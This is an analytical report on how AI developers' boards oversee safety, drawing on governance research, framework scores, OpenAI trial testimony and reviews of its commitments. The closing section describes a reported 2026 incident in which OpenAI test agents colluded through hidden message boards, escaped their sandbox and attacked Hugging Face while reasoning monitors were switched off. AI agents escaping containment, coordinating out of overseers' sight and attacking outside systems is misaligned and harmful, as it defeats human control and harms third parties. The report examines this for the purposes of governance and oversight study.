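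The absence of the word "monitoring" is weaker evidence than it looks. Another director said the job was to ask a lot of questions, and most people would call that a kind of monitoring. Boivie and colleagues also think executives prepare more carefully because they expect those questions. If so, directors can improve a decision without opposing it, as they did at the first company in the invented example.

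Other answers are more worrying for a board whose job includes saying no. Directors saw board service as a way of giving back, and wanted it to be pleasant. When asked about bad colleagues, they often described people who challenged the chief executive too aggressively. New directors were almost always people the board already knew. Chief executives still had great influence over the agenda and the information directors received, and decided which other executives could speak to directors.

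Most of the directors interviewed regarded committee work as necessary but routine, and some called it box-checking. The interviewers had expected to hear that committees did most of the substantive work. In the Israeli companies, committees handled 47% of all items, so they can do much of a board's work even if directors find it dull. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on safety committees, so it would be a serious problem if members treated that work as routine compliance.

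The interviews also show that boards hold "executive sessions" without other staff, sometimes without the chief executive, and keep no record of them. One executive used these sessions to discuss possible acquisitions, explaining, "I don't want to minute it". Interviews are therefore better than minutes for learning about private advice and what directors think their job is. But Boivie and colleagues did not watch any meetings, and people who agree to be interviewed about their board work may take that work more seriously than others do.

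### Whether part-time directors can monitor at all

Five years earlier, Boivie, Bednar and colleagues (2016), in *Are boards designed to fail?*, had reached a more pessimistic conclusion from other people's research. They treated a board as a group of people who must obtain, process and share information, and asked what gets in the way. FM Magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016), a summary by three of the researchers, reports that they examined almost 300 articles and found ten barriers:

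- Directors have other jobs, which may be demanding, complex or very different from the company's business (three barriers).
- Boards may be too large, meet too rarely or have members too unlike one another to trust each other easily. They may also defer to the chief executive out of habit or because that person is powerful (five barriers).
- The company may be too big or too complicated for part-timers to follow (two barriers).

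General Electric, for example, had more than 300,000 employees in 2015, in businesses from aviation to health care. Its directors attended 13 board meetings that year. In a 2016 survey by America's National Association of Corporate Directors, directors put their board work at about 245 hours a year, according to FM Magazine's *6 barriers limiting boards’ strategic oversight*. That is less than five hours a week, though it was 20% more than in 2010. In the same survey, 44% said that a lack of meeting time for strategy moderately or greatly hindered their oversight of it.

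In Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, Ruth Aguilera, one of the researchers, blames the way companies set up their boards rather than the directors' character. The researchers think boards can still advise well and concentrate hard for a short time, for example on an acquisition or a new chief executive.

This distinction is useful for AI developers. A decision to release one unusually dangerous model is a short event, and directors can set aside time for it. Following how staff use that model inside the company for six months requires steady attention, which part-time directors find much harder to give. The review lists obstacles but does not measure how often boards fail, so the "implausible" in its subtitle may be too strong. Some obstacles are also easier to remove than others, since a board can hire analysts to read test results more easily than it can make its members less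 deferential.

### What chairs report in surveys

Surveys can cover more boards than interviews, if enough people answer. For *The impact of board processes on board role performance and effectiveness*, Farquhar (2011) sent a seven-page questionnaire to the chairs of 1,665 companies listed in Britain. Only 74 (4.4%) replied, rating statements about their boards on a seven-point scale.

Farquhar used factor analysis, a method for finding which answers tend to rise and fall together, to see how many roles the boards had. The answers formed two groups, control and service. Strategy did not appear as a third role, which supports researchers who treat it as part of the other two. Boards may still have separate strategic duties, though, and the analysis could miss them if chairs who think well of their board rate all its work similarly.

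The survey's main result is that boards' working habits explained more of the variation in chairs' ratings than facts outsiders can look up, such as the board's size and its share of executives. Those facts explained about 20% of the variation in ratings of the control role and 1% for the service role. When Farquhar added seven working habits, including trust, effort and the quality of communication, the figures rose to 61% and 48%. When all the factors were analysed together, critical debate was the only habit that clearly predicted the control role, and the use of directors' knowledge and skills was the only one that predicted the service role. Critical debate was also the only clear predictor of overall effectiveness.

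These results fit Nicholson and Kiel's view that independence is only one thing a board needs. But the same person rated both the debate and the result, so a chair proud of the board would probably have given high marks for both. Farquhar tested for this bias by comparing the ratings of effectiveness with companies' return on capital. The two were related, but the ratings explained less than 5% of the variation in returns. This is little reassurance, since chairs of profitable companies may feel better about their boards. The exact figures are also unreliable, because a dozen or more variables were fitted to 74 replies.

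In another part of the questionnaire, chairs seemed to find it hard to describe their own boards. When they were asked to pick the closest description, 40% chose a board that mainly trusts and supports managers, and 26% chose one that mainly controls them. These choices did not match their answers to more detailed questions on the same subject. The mismatch was partly due to the detailed questions themselves, because answers to the ones about control were not consistent with each other.

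The survey and the Israeli minutes also give different results on outside directors. Farquhar's chairs reported a stronger control role on boards with more outside directors. In the minutes, boards with a larger share of outside directors took fewer initiatives and asked for less information. "Outside" may not have meant the same in both countries, but the minutes recorded what directors did, while the chairs gave their opinion of it. Surveys are most useful for comparing how directors see different parts of their work, but they cannot establish that a board performs any particular function.

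### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Minutes, interviews and surveys are not designed to detect decoupling. The management scholars James Westphal and Edward Zajac looked for it by comparing companies' announcements with their later conduct. Some companies adopted plans to buy back shares, or to tie executives' pay to long-term results, and then made little or no use of them. Among companies with buyback plans, this was more likely where top executives had more power over the board.

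The comparison works because buybacks and pay are recorded in figures. An outsider could use the same kind of comparison to check whether Anthropic publishes its risk reports on schedule, but not whether the directors read them carefully or changed anything because of them.

### How much carries over to AI developers

Managers nearly always bring the board a single proposal. This finding is the most likely to carry over to AI developers, because full-time managers prepare decisions and part-time directors react to them whatever the company makes. Under Anthropic's usual procedure, directors receive a risk report after the chief executive has acted on it, which resembles how the Israeli board learned of its new partner in an update.

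The findings on deference may apply less well to OpenAI. The American directors wanted pleasant colleagues whom they already knew, whereas Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board after writing that the industry was not on track to make its technology acceptably safe. OpenAI's directors also dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, which is the kind of short, concentrated effort that boards can manage, according to the 2016 review. Neither fact shows how the current directors behave in an ordinary month.

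Directors' financial stakes also differ. The Israeli directors received between $185 and $350 per meeting, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expected directors with more at stake to be more active. Vas Narasimhan's Anthropic shares were worth about $18.7 million at the end of November 2026. But the chairs in Farquhar's study reported a weaker control role where directors owned more of the company. Even if owning shares makes directors more active, they may put the extra effort into growth rather than safety.

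An AI developer's minutes would probably be less candid than the Israeli ones. Shareholders can use an AI developer's minutes in lawsuits, so its lawyers have good reason to make sure the minutes mention every safety briefing and leave out directors' half-formed doubts.

Researchers also have no controlled experiments, because nobody assigns directors or working habits to companies at random. Lively debate may make boards effective, or good companies may attract directors who enjoy debating. A board may ask more questions because it is diligent or because the company is in trouble.

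Even with a complete record of votes, outsiders would need years to learn much about a safety committee. Suppose a committee reviews ten releases a year and objects to 2.5% of them, the rate at which the Israeli boards departed from their chief executives' proposals. If each decision is independent, the chance that it raises no objection in three years is 0.975³⁰, or about 47%. For a committee that approves everything, the chance is 100%, only about twice as high. Over ten years, the first committee's chance of raising no objection falls to 8%. Outsiders could learn more from a single release if they knew what the committee had asked and what the company had changed in response.

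## What outsiders learn by scoring published documents

Most outsiders never see a developer's minutes or interview its directors, so they rely on what the company publishes. Some score these documents against a rubric, a list of things that a good policy should contain or a good company should do. Coders mark each item to produce a percentage, a letter grade or a set of verdicts. The method is cheap, needs no permission from the company and makes companies easy to compare. But Westphal and Zajac detected decoupling by comparing companies' announcements with their later conduct, and a rubric often covers only the announcements.

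### Twelve safety frameworks

The most detailed exercise of this kind is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which researchers at SaferAI published in December 2025. They scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

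A criterion scores 0% if the framework does not mention it, 50% if the framework covers it reasonably well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if the scorers can find nothing to improve. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", because a company can hardly break a promise only to consider something.

One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores until few disagreements remained. This is weaker than having two people score separately, since a reviewer who can see a score may be inclined to accept it. But the team published a reason for each of the 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks, so readers can check any they doubt. A company is also likely to score well if the scorer helped write its framework, and SaferAI disclosed that it had done this for G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came second on governance with 38%.

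Anthropic came first overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. On governance the median was 20%, but a company that copied the best provision from each of its peers would have scored 75%, a wider gap than under any other heading. Developers evidently know how to write more governance rules than most of them have written.

Of the twelve frameworks, only OpenAI's and Naver's scored well on having a board committee that oversees risk, at 90% each. Anthropic's scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. Ten companies scored zero on a further criterion, which was whether some other body also oversees decisions about risk, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.

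The companies scored no better on independent sources of information. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and none scored above 50%. Eight had no executive risk officer. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. If these companies do only what they promise in their frameworks, most of their boards will hear about risks from the managers who create them.

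The overall scores are a poor guide to any of this. Naver scored 90% for its board committee but only 18% for governance as a whole. The committee can therefore carry at most about a fifth of the weight in the governance score, since a larger weight would have put Naver above 18% even with zeros on every other governance criterion. Governance is a quarter of the total, so a company that went from having no board risk committee to having a perfect one would gain at most about five points out of a hundred.

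### Where the AI Safety Index disagrees

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more ground in less depth. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including policies, research papers and news reports. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators that they could weight as they liked. The institute publishes the average grade but keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether a B means that all seven experts agreed or that some gave an A and others a D.

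The institute also sent the companies a survey, which let them describe things they do not publish. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), five of the nine completed it, and Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. Sixteen of the survey's 34 questions were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

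Three of the four indicators in the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's structure and mandate. A board needs staff to be able to warn it, but a company with a good whistleblowing policy could earn much of this grade even if its board never discussed safety.

The table compares the five companies that both projects rated. The earlier letter grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in the same month as the framework evaluation.

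| Company | Board risk committee (frameworks) | All governance (frameworks) | Governance (Index, December 2025) | Governance (Index, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 49% | B- | B |
| OpenAI | 90% | 35% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 12% | C- | C- |
| Meta | 10% or less | 15% | D | D+ |
| xAI | 10% or less | 16% | D | F |

Both projects put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI on governance as a whole, but the framework evaluation puts OpenAI far ahead on the board committee alone. Someone comparing how well placed the two companies' directors are to oversee risk could cite either result. The projects also rank the lower three companies differently. The framework evaluation puts xAI slightly ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta, but the Index puts it below Google DeepMind in both editions and below Meta in the second.

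Timing does not explain why the projects differ on Anthropic and OpenAI, because the December Index ranked the two companies in the same order as the July one. The SaferAI researchers attribute such differences to their focus on explicit commitments in a single document, and regard the various ratings as complementary. That seems right, but it means neither project's governance score can substitute for a judgement about a board.

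The experts' written comments are more useful than their grades of C or C- because, in these cases, they identify particular powers that a board could take up. The experts recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group, the managers who review the evidence before a release. They also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

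### OpenAI's twenty commitments

Not For Private Gain used a different kind of rubric in its September 2026 review. It judged each of the twenty commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It rated five "compliant", eight "presumed compliant", three "potentially noncompliant", one "partially compliant" and one uncertain. For the other two, the deadline had not yet passed.

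Four of the five "compliant" verdicts concern things that outsiders can look up or that would be hard to change quietly. OpenAI still has its headquarters in San Francisco, the Foundation still holds the shares that let it appoint the company's directors, the mission has not changed since the reorganisation, and the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, is still on the website. The fifth concerns the power of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt releases, for which the reviewers relied on court testimony by its chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay.

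"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the reviewers had seen no sign of a breach. That is stronger evidence of compliance when a breach would be easy to see. OpenAI must get the Foundation's approval for a merger or a change of mission, and must notify the attorneys general of some such changes in advance. Nobody has heard of a merger, and one would be hard to hide, so there is good evidence that OpenAI has not broken those two commitments.

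The public record is much weaker evidence that directors on both boards have taken their yearly training, that the company's leaders meet state officials regularly, or that Kolter attends the company's board meetings, because it could look the same if none of this had happened. Outsiders can also only presume that the SSC's contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety exists, because OpenAI has published nothing about it since the agreements. These commitments bear most directly on what the directors do.

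The reviewers did not always treat a lack of published information as a good sign. The agreement under which the company supplies staff and resources to the Foundation is also unpublished, yet they rated that commitment "potentially noncompliant". They reasoned that the Foundation had announced people hired to give out grants, so it would probably have announced anyone hired to help the SSC, and it had not. This is fair evidence, though analysts on loan from the company might never be announced.

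The other two "potentially noncompliant" verdicts are more debatable. One concerns the rule that directors may consider only the mission when they make safety decisions. The reviewers doubted that OpenAI was following this rule, citing incidents such as the July 2026 one in which its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A serious failure is a reason to ask what the directors considered, but they could have considered only the mission and still misjudged the danger, or never have heard about the tests.

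The remaining verdict is on the requirement that most directors be independent. The reviewers accepted that OpenAI meets it on a narrow definition, since Sam Altman is the only manager on the board. But they objected that six of the Foundation's ten directors at the time had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, for instance, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The objection is a good argument for a stricter rule, but the agreement lets the company's board decide which ties count against a director's independence.

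Paul Christiano's appointment on 9 September met one of the commitments on which the verdict was still open, which was to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. The review lists ten directors and does not include him. Counting this commitment as met raises the number of "compliant" verdicts to six.

A lawsuit has since cast doubt on the value of another verdict. In November, California sued the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face incident. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and answered subpoenas mainly with material that was already public. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging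 Face Hack* (2026). The regular meetings may well have taken place, as the reviewers presumed, but if the state's account is right, officials did not get the information they wanted from them.

### The missing mission report

The other open verdict was on the annual public report about progress towards OpenAI's mission. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. If the first year began with the reorganisation in late October 2025, the report is more than a month late.

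Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the report should cover. Outsiders already know a little about most of them from other sources.

| Topic | What is public without the report |
|---|---|
| What counts as a "safety and security" decision | The phrase itself, but not OpenAI's interpretation or the contract |
| How and when the SSC has used its authority | Two formal requests for delay, and other delays after it asked for more data, without details |
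| Resources for the SSC | No known staff of its own |
| How the SSC learned of safety incidents | That it would oversee the Hugging Face investigation, but not what it knew beforehand |
| How directors handle their duties to two boards | That they must take yearly training |
| How OpenAI would stop competing and help a safer rival that was close to building AGI | The promise in the Charter, but no plan for keeping it |
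| Whether a stock market listing would weaken the Foundation's control | The Foundation's present powers, but no confirmation that they would survive |
| How the board decides who is independent | That the board decides, but not its standard or which directors meet it |

Most of the public facts concern rules and powers. Only the row on the SSC's authority includes any action the committee has taken on a release, and outsiders do not know which models it delayed, for how long, or whether the company changed anything as a result.

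The review calls for figures on the SSC's money and staff rather than a general description, so that readers can compare one year with the next. OpenAI could do the same for releases by stating how many the SSC reviewed, delayed, or approved only after a change, without revealing much that a competitor could use. The agreements do not require such figures, but a company that says nothing about its main safety committee would find it hard to argue that it had demonstrated progress towards a mission of benefiting humanity.

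### A report card from critics

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared around the first anniversary of the agreements, is shorter and harsher. On board governance, it concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". That conclusion is defensible, because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on both boards. Some of the supporting detail is harder to defend, such as the claim that Christiano joined at "the last minute", although he joined about six weeks before the deadline.

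The *OpenAI Report Card* also lists business deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal interest, and calls them a pattern of self-dealing. About two months after the agreements, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The shareholdings are a conflict of interest, but whether the deals were improper depends on who negotiated and approved them and whether anyone with a stake recused themselves, which a board's minutes would normally record.

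The two reviews reach different conclusions about safety in OpenAI's mission. The *OpenAI Report Card* compares the mission statement with its older wording and faults OpenAI for dropping safety. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all the safety language when it restructured. Not For Private Gain rated the commitment on the mission "compliant" because it checked only for changes made after the restructuring and found none.

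The *OpenAI Report Card* contains at least one careless claim. Its summary says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the reorganisation, but its longer text spreads the four closures over roughly two years, which would put some of them before the reorganisation.

Both reviews come from critics of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain calls the reorganisation "a major loss for the public", and the *OpenAI Report Card* starts from the view that nobody could realistically have expected OpenAI to put its mission before profit. The reviews may still be right, and critics are more likely than OpenAI's supporters to spend weeks checking twenty commitments. Not For Private Gain also gives OpenAI credit in places. In November 2025 it published five indicators that it meant to follow over the next year, which made it harder to choose tests later that OpenAI was bound to fail.

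However, the reviews are not fully independent of each other. The *OpenAI Report Card* cites Not For Private Gain when it questions whether the SSC has enough resources, so the two together are not much stronger evidence on that point than one. Two of the five people who signed the September review also work for Encode, an advocacy group whose president, Sneha Revanur, was one of the seven graders for the Future of Life Institute's Index.

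### Two ways for a score to be wrong

A score can be too low because a company has not written down what it does. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus describes a safety and risk committee on its board. The SaferAI researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, which did not mention such a committee, so they could not have given credit for one even if it already existed. They had good reasons to score only frameworks, because these are formal commitments and because companies that publish a great deal would otherwise have an advantage. But the resulting 25% reflects only what the policy says.

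The score also went out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, two months after the evaluation, and dropped the commitment to pause that had earned it 50% on another criterion.

A score can also be too high. OpenAI's 90% is based on a framework from April 2025, six months before the reorganisation. OpenAI had still not updated the text by September 2026, so the framework would have received the same score before and after a large change in who oversaw whom. It would also receive that score if the committee met twice a year and approved everything.

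How much outsiders can learn from a score depends on how much better active boards' documents are than idle boards'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of developers with an active safety committee describe it well in their frameworks, and so do 60% of those with an idle one. An outsider who initially gives a committee a 50% chance of being active should raise that to only 57% after reading a good description, since 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 0.57. If every company learns what the scorers want and writes it down, a good description is no longer evidence that the committee is active.

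Institutional theory predicts something like this, and the SaferAI researchers acknowledge that public scoring may encourage companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation. But a low score can still embarrass a company into adopting a rule that it later has to follow. This matters more now under California's SB 53, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine.

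Scoring works better when coders can check a promise against a public event. xAI's framework committed the company to sharing its test results, but xAI then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them, and anyone could see that it was missing. A board's promises are harder to check. If a framework commits a committee to reviewing every dangerous model before release, outsiders see the release but not the review. A company could partly fix this by publishing the date of each review and the committee's decision, so that coders could compare the dates with the releases.

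## What testimony, investigations and lawsuits show about boards under pressure

A company can choose not to publish its safety committee's decisions, but it has more trouble keeping them from a court. Judges can order companies to hand over records, and lying under oath is a crime. Current and former OpenAI directors had to testify in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company went to trial. They described the events around the board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and how the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has used its powers since.

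### Why the board dismissed Altman

The directors' only public reason for firing Altman was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*), and they gave no examples. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School write in their research summary, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (EIN Presswire), that 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors reversed their decision within days, and most then left the board.

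Their replacements joined as part of the deal that brought Altman back. The new board had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the dismissal, and its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a few paragraphs and kept the evidence private. According to the summary, the old board had the right to dismiss Altman, but his conduct did not make it necessary. The summary gave the cause as a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It did not explain what Altman was supposed to have hidden from the directors, so outsiders could not judge whether those conclusions were fair.

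More detail came out at the trial, two and a half years after the dismissal. Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now runs a competitor, accused the company of betraying its charitable purpose. His lawyers used the dismissal to question Altman's honesty, although Musk's claims did not depend on whether the board had treated Altman fairly.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré. Shivon Zilis, a former director, recalled the board's "extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Other witnesses described Altman's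 resistance to the board's oversight (Gold and Delouya, *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer put such accusations to Altman, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of them.

These accounts are relevant to two of the nine functions, reviewing dangerous models and getting information that management has not filtered. They also make the law firm's summary easier to understand, because directors who heard that the chief executive had misled a colleague about a safety review might stop trusting him even if they thought the model was safe.

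Ilya Sutskever, then a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, testified that he had spent months gathering evidence against Altman. The board therefore seems to have relied heavily on a director who worked at the company every day, rather than on any formal channel for complaints. Altman is now the only director who is also a manager, so today's board would have to rely on staff coming forward or make its own enquiries.

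The testimony also helps explain why Altman's dismissal failed. The board had made Murati interim chief executive, but she feared that OpenAI would fall apart, wanted Altman to keep the job, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Since the directors could not convince her, they had little chance of convincing the rest of the staff.

Most of the witnesses had something to gain. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. Murati's evidence is still fairly strong, because she criticised Altman's honesty even though she had wanted him to stay. The reports of the trial do not make clear which incident finally persuaded the directors to act, or whether they had planned for the staff's reaction.

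### What the trial revealed about the present board

Zico Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 is the best evidence so far that the SSC uses its powers. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had also delayed models many times. He said managers had not pushed back, according to the transcript cited by Not For Private Gain. Outside court, Kolter has cited confidentiality in declining to say whether the committee ever blocked a release, according to Tech Now's undated profile *Who Is Zico Kolter*.

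If Kolter's account is true, the SSC has asked for delays, so it does not simply approve everything. He had an interest in making the committee look effective, but it would have been foolish to invent two formal requests that the company's records could disprove. His remark about data also fits the Israeli minutes, which show that directors did more than their votes alone would suggest. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

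Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, was less reassuring when a lawyer asked him whether the OpenAI Foundation had staff for AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, said that the company "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this description ignores the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. His short answer about research staff is weak evidence of how he sees that duty, but it does mean that in May the Foundation had no researchers whom the SSC could ask for a second opinion on the company's tests.

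Altman's evidence on conflicts of interest is also hard to rely on. The court saw a list of his investments, and he described withdrawing from key discussions with companies in which he had a stake, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*. Minutes recording who left the room would be better evidence than his own account. A committee of the House of Representatives asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies, and ten state attorneys general asked the federal securities regulator to examine the company's documents before it sold shares to the public.

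Outsiders who could not call witnesses also used evidence from the trial. In its second week, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups cited the new evidence when they asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit his agreement with OpenAI (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, press release, 2026).

### Ben & Jerry's and directors who do too much

Like OpenAI's directors after them, the directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's used a power that protected a mission and ended up worse off. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to a board of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". According to Fried and Reiter, the two sides settled their disputes in private for about two decades.

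In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. They wanted to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026). Several American states sold their investments in Unilever, an activist investor intervened, and the directors and Unilever fought each other in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses, so the directors' decisions can no longer harm it.

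Fried and Reiter add that Unilever lost billions in market value and that its chief executive resigned. The dispute probably explains only part of this, since Unilever had other troubles in those years, including a failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer-health business. It is clearer that the directors failed, because the sales they wanted to stop became permanent.

Fried and Reiter call such directors "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and can sacrifice investors' profits for a mission. The usual complaint is that guardians will do too little for the mission, because founders, investors and staff with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter agree, but argue that guardians may also take a drastic step that hurts both the investors and the mission, because nobody can hold them to account and they lose no money if they are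 wrong.

Fried and Reiter's other example is OpenAI in 2023. Its directors nearly destroyed the business and may have made it less safe, because several of the people most concerned about safety later left to start competitors. They think the 2025 reorganisation did little to reduce the danger, because the Foundation and the SSC can still override investors. They prefer what they call Anthropic's "kill switch", which lets a large enough majority of stockholders end the Long-Term Benefit Trust and remove the directors it appointed. They expect this threat to make the trustees more careful, and think other companies should want the same arrangement.

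Governance Intelligence reports that Fried and Reiter also see a drawback, since guardians whom investors can remove may be less effective at pursuing safety. That drawback could be serious because the public would bear most of the harm from a dangerous AI model, whereas investors bore much of the damage from the Ben & Jerry's dispute. Stockholders would be most tempted to use the switch when the trustees were blocking something very profitable, whether or not the trustees were right.

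The two failures also only weakly support the remedy. Ben & Jerry's directors lost because Unilever could go around them. The power to dismiss them in 2021 might have saved Unilever money, but the sales would still have continued. At OpenAI, employees forced the reversal without any formal power over the board. Fried and Reiter could fairly reply that guardians who ignore investors and staff will lose in the end anyway, so they should be cautious. That is a good reason for directors to prepare their case and find allies before they act, but it doesn't show that investors should have the last word. Directors can answer to someone else for how they use their power, as OpenAI's partly do to two attorneys general.

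It is also unclear whether the dismissal made OpenAI less safe, because nobody knows what the company would have done if the board had not acted. Fried and Reiter count Murati among the safety-minded people who left, but she had opposed the dismissal and stayed for almost a year afterwards.

The power to end Anthropic's trust may also no longer belong to the people that Fried and Reiter, who wrote before the company published its prospectus, had in mind. Since the listing, the founders have held most of the votes on general shareholder matters. If their special share counts the same way in a stockholder vote on ending the trust, outside investors cannot reach a large majority without them. The trustees would then have to worry more about the founders than about investors, even though the trust is supposed to check the founders' decisions, among others.

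The Ben & Jerry's dispute is well documented because the directors announced their decision and both sides went to court. The record shows how the directors tried to hold the company to its mission, but it mainly covers the period when they failed. During the previous two decades of private disputes, they may have won concessions that never became public. Counting only known cases will therefore make directors who guard a company's mission look more reckless than they are, and the same is probably true of AI developers' boards.

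### The attack on Hugging Face

The SSC faced its hardest known test in summer 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards turned off. Agents (copies of a model working on their own) that were supposed to be isolated from one another began to exchange messages. They exploited flaws in the surrounding software, escaped the test environment, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets online. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and around 700 took part in the attack.

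OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its investigation, gives most of the dates below. The others come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) and from Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July (2026), and its later updates are the main sources on the SSC.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI noticed | What the public knows about the SSC |
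|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note on an improvised message board | No sign that anyone did | Kolter testifies in the Musk trial that day about earlier delays |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission | An internal team, in late May | Nothing |
| 27 June | Staff link suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test | The responders, who advise that stopping it "was not required" | Nothing |
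| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service; OpenAI repairs it and resumes testing | The security team, whose leaders do not know about the message board | Nothing, including whether it had a say in resuming |
| 8 July | Agents get back online and set up a new message board | No sign that anyone did | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height | No sign that anyone did | Nothing |
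| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the attack; OpenAI contacts it as a worried customer | Staff know of the attack but not that OpenAI's models are responsible | Nothing |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it discloses their role | The security team, then the company's leaders | It oversees the review and gets regular briefings on new controls |
| 28 July | OpenAI publishes an update on its findings | | OpenAI promises to go through the finished review with it |
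| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report and summary | | The summary does not mention it |

The public record doesn't show what the SSC knew or did in the ten weeks before 21 July. After that date, the only evidence that the committee was involved is the company's own statements. On 24 July a spokesperson repeated that the review had the committee's "oversight", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). That could mean that members questioned witnesses and demanded changes, or only that they read a draft.

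The SSC probably lacked information more than legal power, since its powers cover development as well as release. The leaders who handled the crash in early July did not know about the message board, so they could not have told the directors about it. OpenAI admits that it handled early warning signs badly and did not pass them on as it should have. If the committee did not know either, its members did not ignore a warning, but they had failed to make sure that one would reach them. This matters for the fourth function, because Kolter's right to see what the company's directors see could not help him while the directors were uninformed.

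The alternative is that someone told the SSC in May or June that agents had reached the internet, and the committee let testing continue. Nobody has published evidence of this, but OpenAI hasn't ruled it out. A list of the dates on which the company briefed the committee could do that without helping hackers or competitors.

A well-informed board might still have found the weak point just by asking which tests ran without monitoring. OpenAI had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

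OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must pass on a concern, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Responders to the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The summary does not specify when the SSC would be told of such an alert. OpenAI's outside investigators did not answer this either, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covered the agents' conduct rather than the directors'.

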